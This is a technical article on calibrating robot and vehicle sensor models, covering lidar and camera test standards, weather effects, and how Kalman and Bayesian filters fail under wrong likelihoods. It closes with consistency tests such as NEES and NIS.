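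The laboratory now has p(z | s) for any brightness below pixel saturation. At the brightness in the example, the standard deviation is √102, or about 1% of the signal.

Many newer cameras process the image before they output it, so their output is no longer linear in the light they receive. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* describes how Release 4.0 of the standard, from June 2021, addressed this by adding a general version that treats the camera as a black box, with photons going in and digital values coming out. Neither the linear version nor the general one covers anything outside the camera, such as the lighting and materials that determine how much light a surface sends towards it.

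### Gyroscopes and Allan variance

A robot can use a gyroscope to track its turning between laser readings. A gyroscope's error includes slow drift, so the ordinary standard deviation of the error tends to grow as the test gets longer, which makes it misleading. Engineers instead use the Allan variance, which the physicist David Allan introduced in 1966 for atomic clocks.

The gyroscope sits still on a bench for several hours, so any change in its output is an error. The engineer divides the record into windows of length τ, computes the average output ȳₖ in each window k, and compares neighbouring windows:

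σ²(τ) = ½ × the average of (ȳₖ₊₁ − ȳₖ)²

The engineer repeats this for many window lengths τ and plots σ against τ. Random noise averages out, so at first the curve falls in proportion to 1/√τ. Drift doesn't average out, so the curve levels off and eventually rises. The falling part of the curve gives the size of the noise, and the level part shows how stable the gyroscope's bias is.

Suppose σ is 0.01° per second for one-second windows and levels off at 0.002° per second after about a minute. Over ten seconds, the noise adds a heading error of about 0.01 × √10 = 0.03°, and a bias of 0.002° per second adds 0.02°. Over an hour, the noise adds 0.6° and the bias 7.2°. A sensor model that included only the noise would look fine in a short test but greatly underestimate the heading error on a long drive.

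The same method works for accelerometers, but it measures their errors only on a quiet bench. On a robot, vibration and temperature changes can add errors that the bench test does not produce.

### Reference distances for laser scanners

A laser scanner measures distance from a point inside its housing. Lidar News' *ASTM E57.02 Standard* explains that nobody can physically reach this point, so no other instrument can measure the true distance from it to a target. The standards organisation ASTM therefore created a test of relative range, for distances from 2 m to 150 m, which checks how well the scanner measures the distance between target positions. A constant offset cancels out of this difference, so the test wouldn't reveal it if every reading were 4 cm too long. To find such an error, the corridor robot's builder would need a separate measurement from the bumper to the wall.

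Very few standard tests for vehicle sensors existed in 2023, according to *AV Sensor Perception Project*, a presentation by Rachakonda from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Methods to evaluate 3D lidars used for automated driving* (Rachakonda, Mane and colleagues, 2025) then presented a common testbed and procedures for testing automotive lidars in a static environment.

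The International Organization for Standardization has since drafted a much broader set of tests, *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (2026). To measure range errors, the laboratory aims the lidar squarely at a flat board that reflects 10% of the light, preferably in bright sunlight and with visibility above 20 km. It reports the average error, the standard deviation, and the probability of detection, which is the share of the beams aimed at the board that return a valid point. The board's calibration must be traceable to NIST, and the laboratory must evaluate uncertainty according to the GUM. The laboratory chooses the test distance and recording time and must document them, so two reports that follow the draft may be hard to compare.

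*Can you see me?*, an article from the international optics society SPIE, reports tests of commercial automotive lidars against similar 10% boards. The standard deviations mostly matched the advertised 2 to 3 cm, but the average error could be 10 cm or more beyond 25 m. When a highly reflective object stood next to the board, the probability of detecting the board fell to between 24% and 65%. The testers were not alarmed, because vehicles carry several kinds of sensor. In a sensor model, though, a weight of 0.05 on lost pulses, measured in a plain corridor, could be far too low beside a reflective sign.

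Moving targets add a difficulty because the laboratory must know where everything was at each moment. Elster (2024), in a doctoral thesis on radar at the Technical University of Darmstadt, used reference sensors to record the vehicles' paths and checked those sensors against an even more accurate reference. Elster then fed the recorded paths into a simulation to compare a radar model's output with the real radar's. This made it possible to separate errors in the radar model from errors in the reference.

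### Weather and ice

Measuring how signals travel outdoors takes much longer. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), its national metrology institute, ran cameras, lidars and radars at a site in Cardington, England, from February 2022 to June 2024. They placed weather instruments around the sensors, which they pointed at well-characterised targets.

*Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024), a discussion paper from the Met Office and NPL, concerns the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive. Engineers usually describe rain in an ODD by its intensity in millimetres per hour. Intensity depends on the volume and falling speed of the drops, whereas the loss of a radar signal depends on drop size in a different and highly non-linear way. The paper uses drop sizes measured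 around the UK to calculate the loss for a 77 GHz car radar, and shows that rain of a single intensity could produce a wide range of losses. A sensor model that includes only rain intensity must therefore have a broader distribution than one that includes drop size.

Lidar was even more erratic. On 20 October 2022, a downpour, moderate rain and then overnight fog passed over three identical targets at 16 m, 53 m and 69 m. In practically the same weather, the return could strengthen from one target, weaken from another and stay the same from the third. The researchers suspect that water on the sensor and targets, along with small details of the viewing angle, was partly responsible. They conclude that no simulation will ever reproduce these effects perfectly, and that the limit at which a sensor stops working reliably is uncertain.

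Reference instruments also fail. Devoto (2026), in *Machine Learning for Visibility Range Forecasting and Classification*, found gaps of up to 41 days in the Cardington weather data and a lowest recorded air pressure of about minus 8.9 billion hectopascals. Impossible values like that are easy to remove, but a barometer's small errors would be harder to notice.

Ice affects lidar returns differently depending on the surface it covers, and a single correction for ice would not fit all the surfaces tested in one recent experiment. TechWorks' *Evaluating the impact of temperature and ice accumulation for lidar* (2026) reports the experiment, which came from Sim4CAMSens, a UK project that included NPL. The team cooled a chamber from 20 °C to −15 °C and sprayed water onto a road sign, some plants, a glass panel and a metal radar reflector in eight layers, letting each freeze before adding the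 next. The light returning from the sign and the plants weakened until the sixth layer. The return from the glass dropped sharply after the second layer, while the return from the metal reflector became stronger. The ice reduced the number of points the lidar detected on the plants and the glass, but not on the sign.

Researchers are turning such measurements into models. For example, *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* (Alavi, Illing and colleagues, 2025) presents mathematical models of lidar uncertainty in fog, rain, snow, dust and smog. The Cardington results suggest that such models will need many more inputs than vehicles currently measure on the road.

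### What else is in the scene

ISO's draft tests for false points that arise inside the lidar, or because a beam hits the edge of one object and the surface behind it. It excludes false points caused by reflections in shiny surfaces or wet roads, and by rain, spray and dust. This is reasonable for a device test, because how often these errors occur depends on where people use the lidar. But such errors could make the corridor robot misjudge its distance to the wall.

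In principle, an engineer could survey the scene as well. For the corridor robot, the engineer would choose buildings at random from those where it will work and count the glass doors, mirrors and people. If the engineer counted them with the robot's own perception software, the survey would not be independent, because the software would miss the same glass doors again. A survey also goes out of date when somebody refurbishes a building. If 300 randomly chosen corridors contain no glass doors, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of corridors have one.

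### The limit on rare errors

That 1% comes from a general rule. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

To show that the corridor laser fails at most once in a million firings, a laboratory needs 3 million firings without a failure, which takes 83 hours at ten per second. The rule requires independent trials, though, and 3 million readings of one wall test the laser on only one wall. The errors that matter most may change only when the robot enters a different building.

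Safety targets are often stated as failure rates per hour. To show a rate below one in ten million per hour, testers need about 30 million hours without a failure. Running day and night, one sensor would take about 3,400 years and a thousand sensors would take about 3.4 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. A change to the sensor's hardware or software would also cast doubt on the hours already collected.

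Fitting a bell curve to a sensor's common errors can greatly underestimate how often large ones occur. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reported on the same lidar tests as SPIE and gave an average standard deviation of 2.9 cm. If the errors were Gaussian with that spread and centred on zero, an error of 20 cm or more would occur about once in 200 billion readings, but the testers saw errors that large. Some of them may have come from a constant offset, but the testers also found that the distribution was not Gaussian. Calculating rare errors from common ones means using a fitted model beyond the range of its data, which OIML's guide warns against. Aviation engineers use overbounds, which deliberately give large errors at least as much probability as they really have, but they still need evidence about how often large errors occur.

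A laboratory can also provoke a rare failure on purpose, for example by putting a glass door in front of the laser a few hundred times and measuring how often the laser misses it. The overall failure rate is the rate at which the robot meets glass doors multiplied by the probability that the laser misses one. That probability takes an afternoon to measure. If the laser misses nearly every glass door, the whole guarantee depends on how often the robot meets one, which has to come from a survey of buildings.

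## What a wrong sensor model does to the estimate

Even a carefully measured sensor model contains some wrong numbers, such as a guess at how often corridors have glass doors. Random noise averages out as readings accumulate, but the effects of a wrong likelihood generally don't. The estimate settles on one answer and the reported uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but the answer can be wrong and the uncertainty far too small.

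### Where the posterior ends up

Each reading z multiplies the odds of state a against state b by p(z | a) / p(z | b). After n readings, the log odds have therefore changed by about n times the average of ln [p(z | a) / p(z | b)]. This average is over the true density of readings, p₀(z), which nobody knows exactly.

Relative entropy, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's prediction for a state x is from that true density:

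D(x) = ∫ p₀(z) ln [p₀(z) / p(z | x)] dz

The log-odds of a against b grow by D(b) − D(a) per reading on average. If D(a) is even slightly smaller than D(b), the probability of b shrinks exponentially with the number of readings. The prior adds only a constant to the log-odds, so it soon stops mattering unless it gave a state zero probability.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set of states called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true state when the model is correct, but it can contain several states when the model is wrong, and the posterior may then never settle on one. Suppose the corridor robot's map allows a wall at 9 m or at 11 m, and the real readings scatter around 10 m. Neither state is closer to the truth, but a single reading of 9.9 m favours the 9 m wall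 by e²⁰, or about 500 million to one. As readings arrive, the log-odds wander at random, so the robot is nearly certain of one wall for a while and later nearly certain of the other.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that if one state is closest to the truth and the model is smooth, the posterior approaches a bell curve that narrows around that state as readings accumulate. For a given number of readings, the curve's width depends only on how steeply D(x) rises on either side of that state. The real scatter of the estimate also depends on how much the readings vary, so the two widths are guaranteed to match only if the model is right.

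Suppose the laser's readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 m instead of the assumed 0.1 m. The software's 95% interval then contains the closest state only 49% of the time. This percentage is the same after 100 readings as after 100,000, because the interval's width and the real scatter of the estimate both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A wrong model can also make the software too cautious. If the readings' standard deviation is really 0.05 m, the interval contains the closest state 99.99% of the time.

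A more flexible model helps only if it can represent the true distribution. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that even models with infinitely many parameters concentrate on the closest distribution the prior allows.

### An unmodelled offset

Suppose the robot stands 10 m from the wall and every laser reading is 0.3 m too long, perhaps because nobody measured the distance from the laser's internal zero point to the bumper. The software assumes independent noise of 0.1 m and no offset.

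| Readings | Reported standard deviation | Error of the estimate | Error in reported standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 3 |
| 100 | 0.01 m | 0.3 m | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 m | 0.3 m | 300 |

The relative entropy at the true distance is 0.3² / (2 × 0.1²) = 4.5, so an average reading multiplies the odds in favor of 10.3 m over the true distance by e^4.5, or about 90. At 10.3 m the relative entropy is zero, because a laser with no offset and a wall at 10.3 m would produce the same distribution of readings. The model therefore isn't misspecified in the strict sense, even though it gives the wrong distance.

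### Beams that share an error

A laser scanner sends out many beams at once, and their errors are often related. A person's body blocks several neighbouring beams, and a wall drawn in the wrong place on the map affects every beam that hits it. If n beams each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 100 beams, σ = 0.1 m and ρ = 0.1, the bracket is 10.9. Software that assumes independence reports a standard deviation of 0.01 m, but the true value is 0.033 m, about 3.3 times as large. The 100 beams carry as much information as about nine independent ones. With 1,000 beams, the reported standard deviation falls to 0.003 m while the true one stays near 0.032 m, about ten times as large. A correlation of 0.1 would be easy to overlook in a plot of two beams' errors.

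De Laet and colleagues describe the resulting likelihoods as overly peaked. This is a problem for a particle filter, which has only a limited number of guesses. With 100 supposedly independent beams, a guess only 5 cm from the true distance has a likelihood of e^−12.5 times the peak, or about four millionths of it. If no guess is closer, the filter can only select from bad ones.

### Filter divergence

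Engineers met these problems soon after they began using the Kalman filter. Heffes (1966), in *The effect of erroneous models on the Kalman filter response*, derived an equation for the actual error of a filter whose assumed noise is wrong. For a single unchanging quantity, it reduces to

actual variance after = (1 − K)² × actual variance before + K² × true noise variance

where K is the gain that the filter computes from its assumed noise. If the corridor laser's true noise is 0.3 m instead of 0.1 m, the filter reports 0.1 m after one reading and the actual standard deviation is 0.3 m. The equation needs the true noise variance as an input, so engineers use it to find out in advance how much a given mistake would matter.

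*Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters* (Nishimura, 1970), a Jet Propulsion Laboratory report, applies this kind of analysis to spacecraft tracking. It proves that the reported variance is an upper bound on the actual variance if the assumed starting uncertainty, motion noise and sensor noise are all at least as large as the true ones. The theorem requires correct linear equations for the motion and the sensor, and noise that is independent from one moment to the next, so it does not cover an offset that persists between readings.

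Errors in the motion model can be worse. Suppose the robot moves towards the wall at 1 mm per reading, but the filter's motion model treats it as stationary. The filter gives every past reading equal weight, so its estimate lags further behind with each reading. The table shows how the result changes if the engineer adds some random movement between readings to the motion model. The lag in the first row is after 1,000 readings.

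| Assumed random movement per reading | Reported standard deviation | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 cm and shrinking | 50 cm and growing |
| 1 mm | 1 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 cm | 3 cm | 1 cm |

Engineers call this failure divergence. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, distinguished "true" from "apparent" divergence. In the table, the filter that assumes no movement shows true divergence because its error grows without limit. The filter that assumes 1 mm shows apparent divergence because its error levels off, but at ten times the reported error. Fitzgerald also showed that assuming more random motion does not always fix divergence. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, had earlier given conditions under which the actual error stays bounded despite wrong models, although it can still be much larger than the reported error.

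Overconfidence can arise even if the sensor model is right. Julier and Uhlmann (2001), in *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, studied a standard filter that estimates a vehicle's position while mapping the beacons around it. The sensor measures each beacon's distance and direction, which depend non-linearly on the vehicle's position, so the filter uses a linear approximation at its current estimate. The estimate changes slightly with every reading, which makes the approximations slightly inconsistent with each other. This inconsistency lowers the filter's calculated uncertainty as if it had received more information.

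A parked vehicle with an uncertain heading provably always ends up with an inconsistent map. In one simulation, the vehicle repeatedly observed a single beacon, which cannot reveal which way the vehicle is facing. The reported variance of its heading still fell below 6% of its starting value, so the standard deviation shrank from 5° to about 1.2°. Assuming noisier readings can't prevent this, because the flaw exists at every finite noise level. With a moving vehicle and five beacons, the filter appeared consistent for 3,000 steps but was inconsistent before step 5,000. Most published tests at the time covered only a few hundred steps.

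### More noise, smaller powers and fewer beams

The simplest remedy is to assume more noise than the laboratory measured. If the engineer knows that the 100 beams have a correlation of 0.1, setting σ to 0.33 m makes the reported uncertainty correct. However, the filter then responds more slowly to good readings. Nishimura found that assuming too much noise can make the estimate of a spacecraft's position much less certain than necessary, although assuming too little is more dangerous.

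Tempering has a similar effect. The software raises the likelihood to a power β below one before applying Bayes' rule:

p(x | z) ∝ p(z | x)^β p(x)

Tempering a Gaussian likelihood with exponent β is the same as multiplying its noise variance by 1/β, so β = 1/10.9 also corrects the 100 beams. With the beam model, tempering weakens every kind of evidence. A reading of 4 m then favours a wall at 4 m over one at 10 m by about 1.7 to 1, down from about 280 to 1. The tempered function is also generally no longer a probability density for the readings, so a verifier can't use it as the sensor model in a proof.

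Choosing β is hard. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) examines ways to choose it and notes that under a wrong model the true coverage of an interval can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, shows that coverage is right in the long run if the posterior's covariance matches that of the estimate's actual errors, and that many common choices fail this condition. A single β widens the posterior by the same factor in every direction. If a robot's heading estimate is overconfident by a factor of three and its distance estimate isn't, no single β can give both the right width.

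Engineers can also use fewer beams, as Nav2's default settings do. If the robot uses only every tenth beam and these are far enough apart to be independent, the reported 0.032 m is correct. If their correlation is still 0.1, the true figure is 0.044 m. A robot can use a few beams to find its position but should use all of them to avoid collisions, because the discarded beams might have detected a narrow obstacle.

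A more ambitious approach models the whole scan at once. De Laet and colleagues describe earlier models that treat all the beams as jointly Gaussian with learned correlations, an assumption that doesn't suit corridors where people walk about. Their own model represents the distribution with samples, so the distribution can have several peaks.

None of these remedies corrects the 0.3 m offset. To report an uncertainty of 0.3 m, the software would have to assume noise of 3 m after 100 readings and 30 m after 10,000. A better approach is to add the offset to the state as an unknown with its own prior. If that prior has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the reported uncertainty of the distance never falls below about 0.29 m, however long the robot stands there. The engineer has to get the prior's standard deviation from a source other than these readings.

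### Discounting surprising readings

*A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) explains that the Kalman filter is sensitive to outliers because a Gaussian gives them almost no probability, so one bad reading can disturb the estimate for a long time. The remedy is a likelihood with heavier tails. The beam model's terms for unmapped objects and random readings provide such tails.

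Generalised Bayesian updating achieves the same thing without a new noise model. It replaces the logarithm of the likelihood in Bayes' rule with another measure of how badly a state fits the reading. In Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, the filter multiplies the log-likelihood by a weight that falls as the reading moves away from the predicted one. A common choice is

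weight = 1 / (1 + r² / c²)

where r is the difference in standard deviations of the noise and c is a threshold.

Suppose the robot expects to read 10 m, and its estimate and the laser each have an uncertainty of 0.1 m. A person then steps in front of the beam, and the laser returns 6 m. An ordinary Kalman filter moves the estimate halfway, to 8 m. With c = 1, the reading gets a weight of 1/1,601 and the estimate moves by 2.5 mm. The weighted update takes no longer to compute than the ordinary one.

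The method also down-weights correct readings that are far from what it predicts. If somebody picked the robot up and put it down 4 m closer to the wall, the 6 m reading would be correct, but the estimate would still move by only 2.5 mm. *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (2025) describes this slow recovery as a drawback of down-weighting. Duran-Martin and colleagues list other limitations, including that the engineer must already know the variance of the normal noise.

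*Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (Reimann and Reich, 2026) compares this weighted filter with a new one that can also give an unsurprising reading up to twice its normal weight. Reimann and Reich ran 2,500 simulations of a target moving in two dimensions at each of many settings. Up to a quarter of the readings had noise between 2.5 and 27.5 times larger than the filters assumed. They then repeated the comparison on a 40-variable model of the atmosphere, with 500 runs at each setting. The table shows how often each filter's 90% intervals contained the truth, as a median across all settings where the noise could be larger than assumed.

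| Filter | Target, correct noise model | Target, all settings | Atmosphere, correct noise model | Atmosphere, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 64% | 92% | 12% |
| Weighted | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| Reimann and Reich's | 86% | 86% | 92% | 91% |

Both robust filters kept their coverage where the ordinary one lost track. But the bad readings in these simulations were as likely to be too high as too low, so the simulations don't test the effect of a systematic error. *Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller demonstration. In a single simulated run with outliers, a heavy-tailed filter halved the typical error and raised the coverage of the 90% intervals from 76% to 87%.

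These methods all assume that most readings are good. De Laet and colleagues cite earlier work showing that sensor models that account for the average effect of blocked beams become inadequate once more than half the readings are corrupted. With the 0.3 m offset, the predicted reading soon reaches 10.3 m. After that, no reading looks surprising, so they all get full weight.

### Filters that stay uncertain

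Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, changed what the filter optimises. Bayes' rule can be written as a search for the distribution q over states that minimises a loss plus its relative entropy from the prior. The two approaches use different losses:

Bayes: the average over q of −ln p(z | x)

Predictively oriented: −ln of the average over q of p(z | x)

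Bayes' loss scores each state separately, so with enough data the best q is a narrow spike at the state that best fits the readings. The new loss scores the combined prediction of all the states in q. If the real readings spread more widely than the sensor model allows, q has to stay wide to predict them. If a laser's real scatter is 0.3 m but the model assumes 0.1 m, q would tend towards a standard deviation of √(0.09 − 0.01), or about 0.28 m. The average of 100 such readings is accurate to 0.03 m, so q would greatly overstate the uncertainty. For the constant 0.3 m offset, q would still shrink to a spike at 10.3 m, because that spike predicts the readings perfectly.

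The paper's first experiment tracked an object in two dimensions, with 500 repetitions of three kinds of error. The new filter was the most accurate when the motion model was wrong, but a weighted filter did better when the sensor noise model was wrong. In a second experiment, on a 60-variable atmosphere model with hidden changes in its dynamics, two outlier-robust filters did worse than an ordinary one because the changes made correct readings look like outliers, and the filters rejected several in a row. The new filter ran 10 to 20 times slower than a Kalman filter.

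*An Unscented PrO Kalman Filter* (Kean, Shen and Oates, 2026) improved the method for strongly non-linear motion by passing sample points through the motion model instead of approximating it by a straight line. Over 100 simulated runs of the atmosphere model, the older version's squared error averaged 3.3 times the new one's, and the new version had the lower error in every run. It was around 50 times slower than ordinary filters. In the main tests, the sensor's noise was exactly as the filters assumed and only the motion model was wrong, so these tests offer little evidence about faulty sensor models.

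### Sets of likelihoods

An engineer who can't justify a single likelihood can use several and keep the posterior from each. Suppose the laser's offset could be anything between −0.3 m and 0.3 m, and 100 readings average 10.3 m. Each possible offset gives a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.01 m, and the centres of these posteriors run from 10.0 m to 10.6 m. If we allow two standard deviations at each end, the wall is between 9.98 m and 10.62 m away, and the robot should plan to stop as if the wall were 9.98 m away.

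This suits a safety proof better than the other remedies, because the verifier can check the worst case without deciding how probable each offset is. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for it by letting a world model return a set of distributions. But the 0.6 m range never narrows, however many readings arrive. If the offset can change over time, the software also has to track many combinations of offsets or replace them with a looser bound. The bound is valid only if the set includes the true offset, so a laser with an offset of 0.5 m would invalidate it.

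### Errors that leave no trace in the readings

An engineer cannot detect an error from the readings alone if some wrong state would produce the same readings without that error. Engineers can test a running filter by comparing each reading with the filter's prediction, but no such test would detect the 0.3 m offset on a parked robot.

Driving the robot toward the wall reveals some hidden errors. If the laser's readings are all 3% too long, they fall by 5.15 m while the wheels measure 5 m of travel, and the difference shows that one of the two is wrong. A constant offset cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another, as in the ASTM test of relative range, so driving doesn't reveal it. The robot would find the offset only by touching the wall, where the laser would still read 0.3 m.

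A laser can't detect a glass door if its beam always passes through the glass. Every reading is consistent with a clear corridor and a wall behind the door, so taking more readings won't reveal the door. Sonar would detect the glass, and a map of the building's doors would show the door.

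## Testing a running filter for a wrong sensor model

Before each reading, a filter predicts what the sensor will return. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the innovation. If the models are right, the innovations have a known average size and follow no pattern, so engineers can test a running filter without knowing the true state. When they do know the true state, they can test the estimate against it directly.

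### Testing against the true state

The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, compares the error of an estimate with the uncertainty the filter reported for it:

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

Here e is the list of errors in the estimated quantities and P is the reported covariance. For a single quantity, such as the distance to a wall, the NEES is the squared error divided by the reported variance. If a filter is consistent, meaning that its errors agree with its reported uncertainty, its NEES values follow a chi-square distribution. This is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard Gaussian variables, and its average equals the number of variables in the sum. The table gives the values that such a sum exceeds only 5% or 1% of the time.

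| Number of quantities | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 6.63 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 9.21 |
| 3 | 7.81 | 11.34 |
| 6 | 12.59 | 16.81 |

After its first reading, the corridor robot put the wall at 9.21 m with a standard deviation of 0.0995 m. If a tape measure gives 9.40 m, the NEES is 3.7, just under the 95% threshold. A single run is weak evidence about whether a filter is consistent, and *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) recommends averaging the NEES over many. Over 50 independent runs, a consistent filter's average has a 95% probability of lying between 0.65 and 1.43. The filter is overconfident if the average is above this range and too cautious if it is below. The parked robot whose laser reads 0.3 m too long would have a NEES of about 900 after 100 readings, so one tape measurement would be enough to reveal the error.

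The NEES needs the true state, so engineers mostly use it in simulation or on a test track with a more accurate reference instrument.

### Testing against the next reading

The normalised innovation squared, or NIS, needs only the readings:

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν, with S = H P Hᵀ + R

Here ν is the innovation, and S is the covariance the filter predicts for it. P is now the uncertainty in the state before the reading, H converts errors in the state into errors in the predicted reading, and R is the sensor's assumed noise. If the models are correct, linear and Gaussian, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution whose mean is the number of measured quantities.

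Suppose the robot stays where it is and the laser returns 9.60 m. The innovation is 9.60 − 9.21 = 0.39 m. Its expected variance is 0.0099 + 0.01 = 0.0199, so the NIS is about 7.7, above the 99% threshold of 6.63. If the model were right, a reading at least this surprising would occur about once in 180 readings. Piché's *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency* (2016) shows that the NIS test is equivalent to a standard Bayesian check of a model against new data and needs no repeated experiments.

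The test is much weaker when the filter is uncertain. Before the first reading, the robot's uncertainty was 1 m, so any reading between about 7.4 m and 12.6 m would have passed.

Averaging the NIS over many readings makes smaller errors in the sensor model detectable. According to *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020), the sum of the NIS over K readings follows a chi-square distribution with K times as many degrees of freedom as a single reading. The average over 100 single-valued readings should therefore lie between about 0.74 and 1.30. If the laser's true noise were 0.3 m instead of 0.1 m, the average would be about 9. If the true noise were 0.12 m, the average would fall outside this range about three times in four, and at 0.11 m only about three times in ten.

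### Errors that cancel, and the whiteness test

The NIS can look correct when two assumptions are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose a robot starts at a distance from the wall known with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, drives 1 m and takes a laser reading. The filter assumes standard deviations of 0.2 m for wheel slip and 0.1 m for laser noise, but the true values are 0.1 m and 0.2 m. The innovation's variance is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06 m² in either case, so the NIS averages 1, as it would with a correct model. But the filter gives the laser too much weight. Its computed standard deviation is 0.09 m, while the standard deviation of its actual errors is 0.17 m, so the NEES averages 3.4 instead of 1.

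A check on whether successive innovations are correlated can catch this. Engineers call it a whiteness test, after white noise, and compute the autocorrelation at each time shift ℓ:

r(ℓ) = Σ νₖ νₖ₊ℓ / Σ νₖ²

With K innovations from a correct filter, about 95% of these values lie within ±1.96/√K, or about ±0.2 for 100 innovations. *A Kalman Filter Approach for Biomolecular Systems with Noise Covariance Updating* (2017) computes r for every shift from 1 to 100 and reports the percentage outside these limits. If the robot drives a second metre with the slip and laser figures swapped, its two innovations have a correlation of about −0.44. The filter moves its estimate too far toward the first noisy reading, so the second innovation tends to have the opposite sign.

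A filter can fail the whiteness test and still produce accurate estimates. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) describes a simulated epidemic modelled on Italy's third COVID-19 wave. The innovations for vaccinations were strongly correlated because of how the simulation interpolated daily data, but the estimates stayed accurate.

With several sensors, errors in the assumed variances can also cancel. If a robot's laser has 1.5 times the assumed variance and its sonar has half the assumed variance, the combined NIS still averages 2, as it would if both assumptions were correct. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (Forsling, Julier and Hendeby, 2024) proposes a matrix version of the NIS, which would show the 1.5 and the 0.5 separately in this example.

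### Offsets that the filter absorbs

None of the tests that use only the readings can detect a constant offset once the filter has absorbed it, as with the parked robot's 0.3 m. Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, analyses the problem for weather forecasting, where meteorologists use a filter's average corrections to find errors in the forecast model. In the simplest case, a sensor directly measures one quantity that doesn't change. If b is the average error of the filter's prediction and K is the gain, each reading changes it as follows:

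new b = (1 − K) × old b + K × offset

The average innovation, which is the offset minus b, therefore falls to zero. With a gain of 0.1, the filter absorbs 65% of a new offset in ten readings and 99% in 44. At ten readings a second, a monitor has only a few seconds to detect the offset.

Bach also proves that if the model is linear, no method that uses only the observations can identify a model error that causes a constant shift in a part of the state that the sensors do not measure. Even methods that add the bias to the state cannot do so. Some of these errors become identifiable when the motion is non-linear.

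An offset that grows slowly never produces a noticeable innovation. If the laser warms up and its readings lengthen by 1 mm a minute, the filter with a gain of 0.1 has an average innovation of less than 0.02 mm, while the noise is 100 mm. After five hours the estimate is wrong by 0.3 m and the NIS still averages 1.

### Gating can discard the evidence

Many filters reject any reading whose NIS exceeds a threshold, which is called gating. Gating protects the estimate from isolated bad readings but also lowers the average NIS of the readings that remain. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) derives the size of this effect. With two measured quantities and a gate that accepts 95% of correct readings, the accepted readings have an average NIS of 1.685 instead of 2. If several readings pass the gate and the filter uses the one closest to its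 prediction, the average falls further, to 0.91 with two candidates and 0.19 with ten.

For the corridor laser with a 99% gate, the average should be 0.92 instead of 1. Suppose one beam in ten passes through an open doorway to a wall 3 m further away. The gate rejects all of those readings, and the average for the rest is still 0.92. But the share of rejected readings rises from 1% to about 11%, so a monitor should count rejections.

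Like down-weighting, gating can keep a filter on a wrong estimate after somebody moves the robot 4 m closer to the wall. If the motion model allows 1 cm of random movement per reading, the gate rejects every correct reading until the filter's uncertainty has grown to about 1.55 m, which takes around 24,000 readings, or 40 minutes.

### Tuning a filter until it passes

Engineers often tune a filter's noise settings by hand until its statistics look right. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) automates this by feeding the filter readings from a detailed simulator and searching for settings that bring the averages of those statistics close to their expected values. *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021) uses the absolute value of log(average / expected value) as the tuning objective, so an average of twice the expected value counts as much as an average of half of it. In *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning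 through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Chen, Biggie and colleagues build the chi-square distribution itself into the objective. The adaptive filter in *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics of the Process Noise* (2026) adjusts its motion model to make its innovations as white as possible.

Once an engineer has tuned a filter this way, passing the same test is no longer independent evidence that the model is right. In the corridor laser's uncertainty budget, for example, most of the 0.099 m came from errors that stay the same while the robot faces one wall, and only 0.030 m was scatter between readings. If the filter models the whole 0.099 m as independent noise, the innovations are much smaller than predicted, and the NIS averages about 0.09. An engineer who relied on the NIS would conclude that the assumed noise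 was too large and reduce it to 0.030 m. This would bring the average NIS to 1 but raise the NEES after 100 readings from about 90 to almost 1,000.

Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel found the same pattern when they simulated tracking a drone with mobile-phone signals (*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, 2026). The NIS averaged 0.55 against an expected 3, which suggested excessive caution, while the NEES averaged 23.29 against an expected 4. The distance measurement had a consistent error of about −8 m with a spread of only 2.3 m, so repeated readings agreed and made the filter more confident. The filter also relied on an assumed altitude. No single sensor noise setting could correct both statistics.

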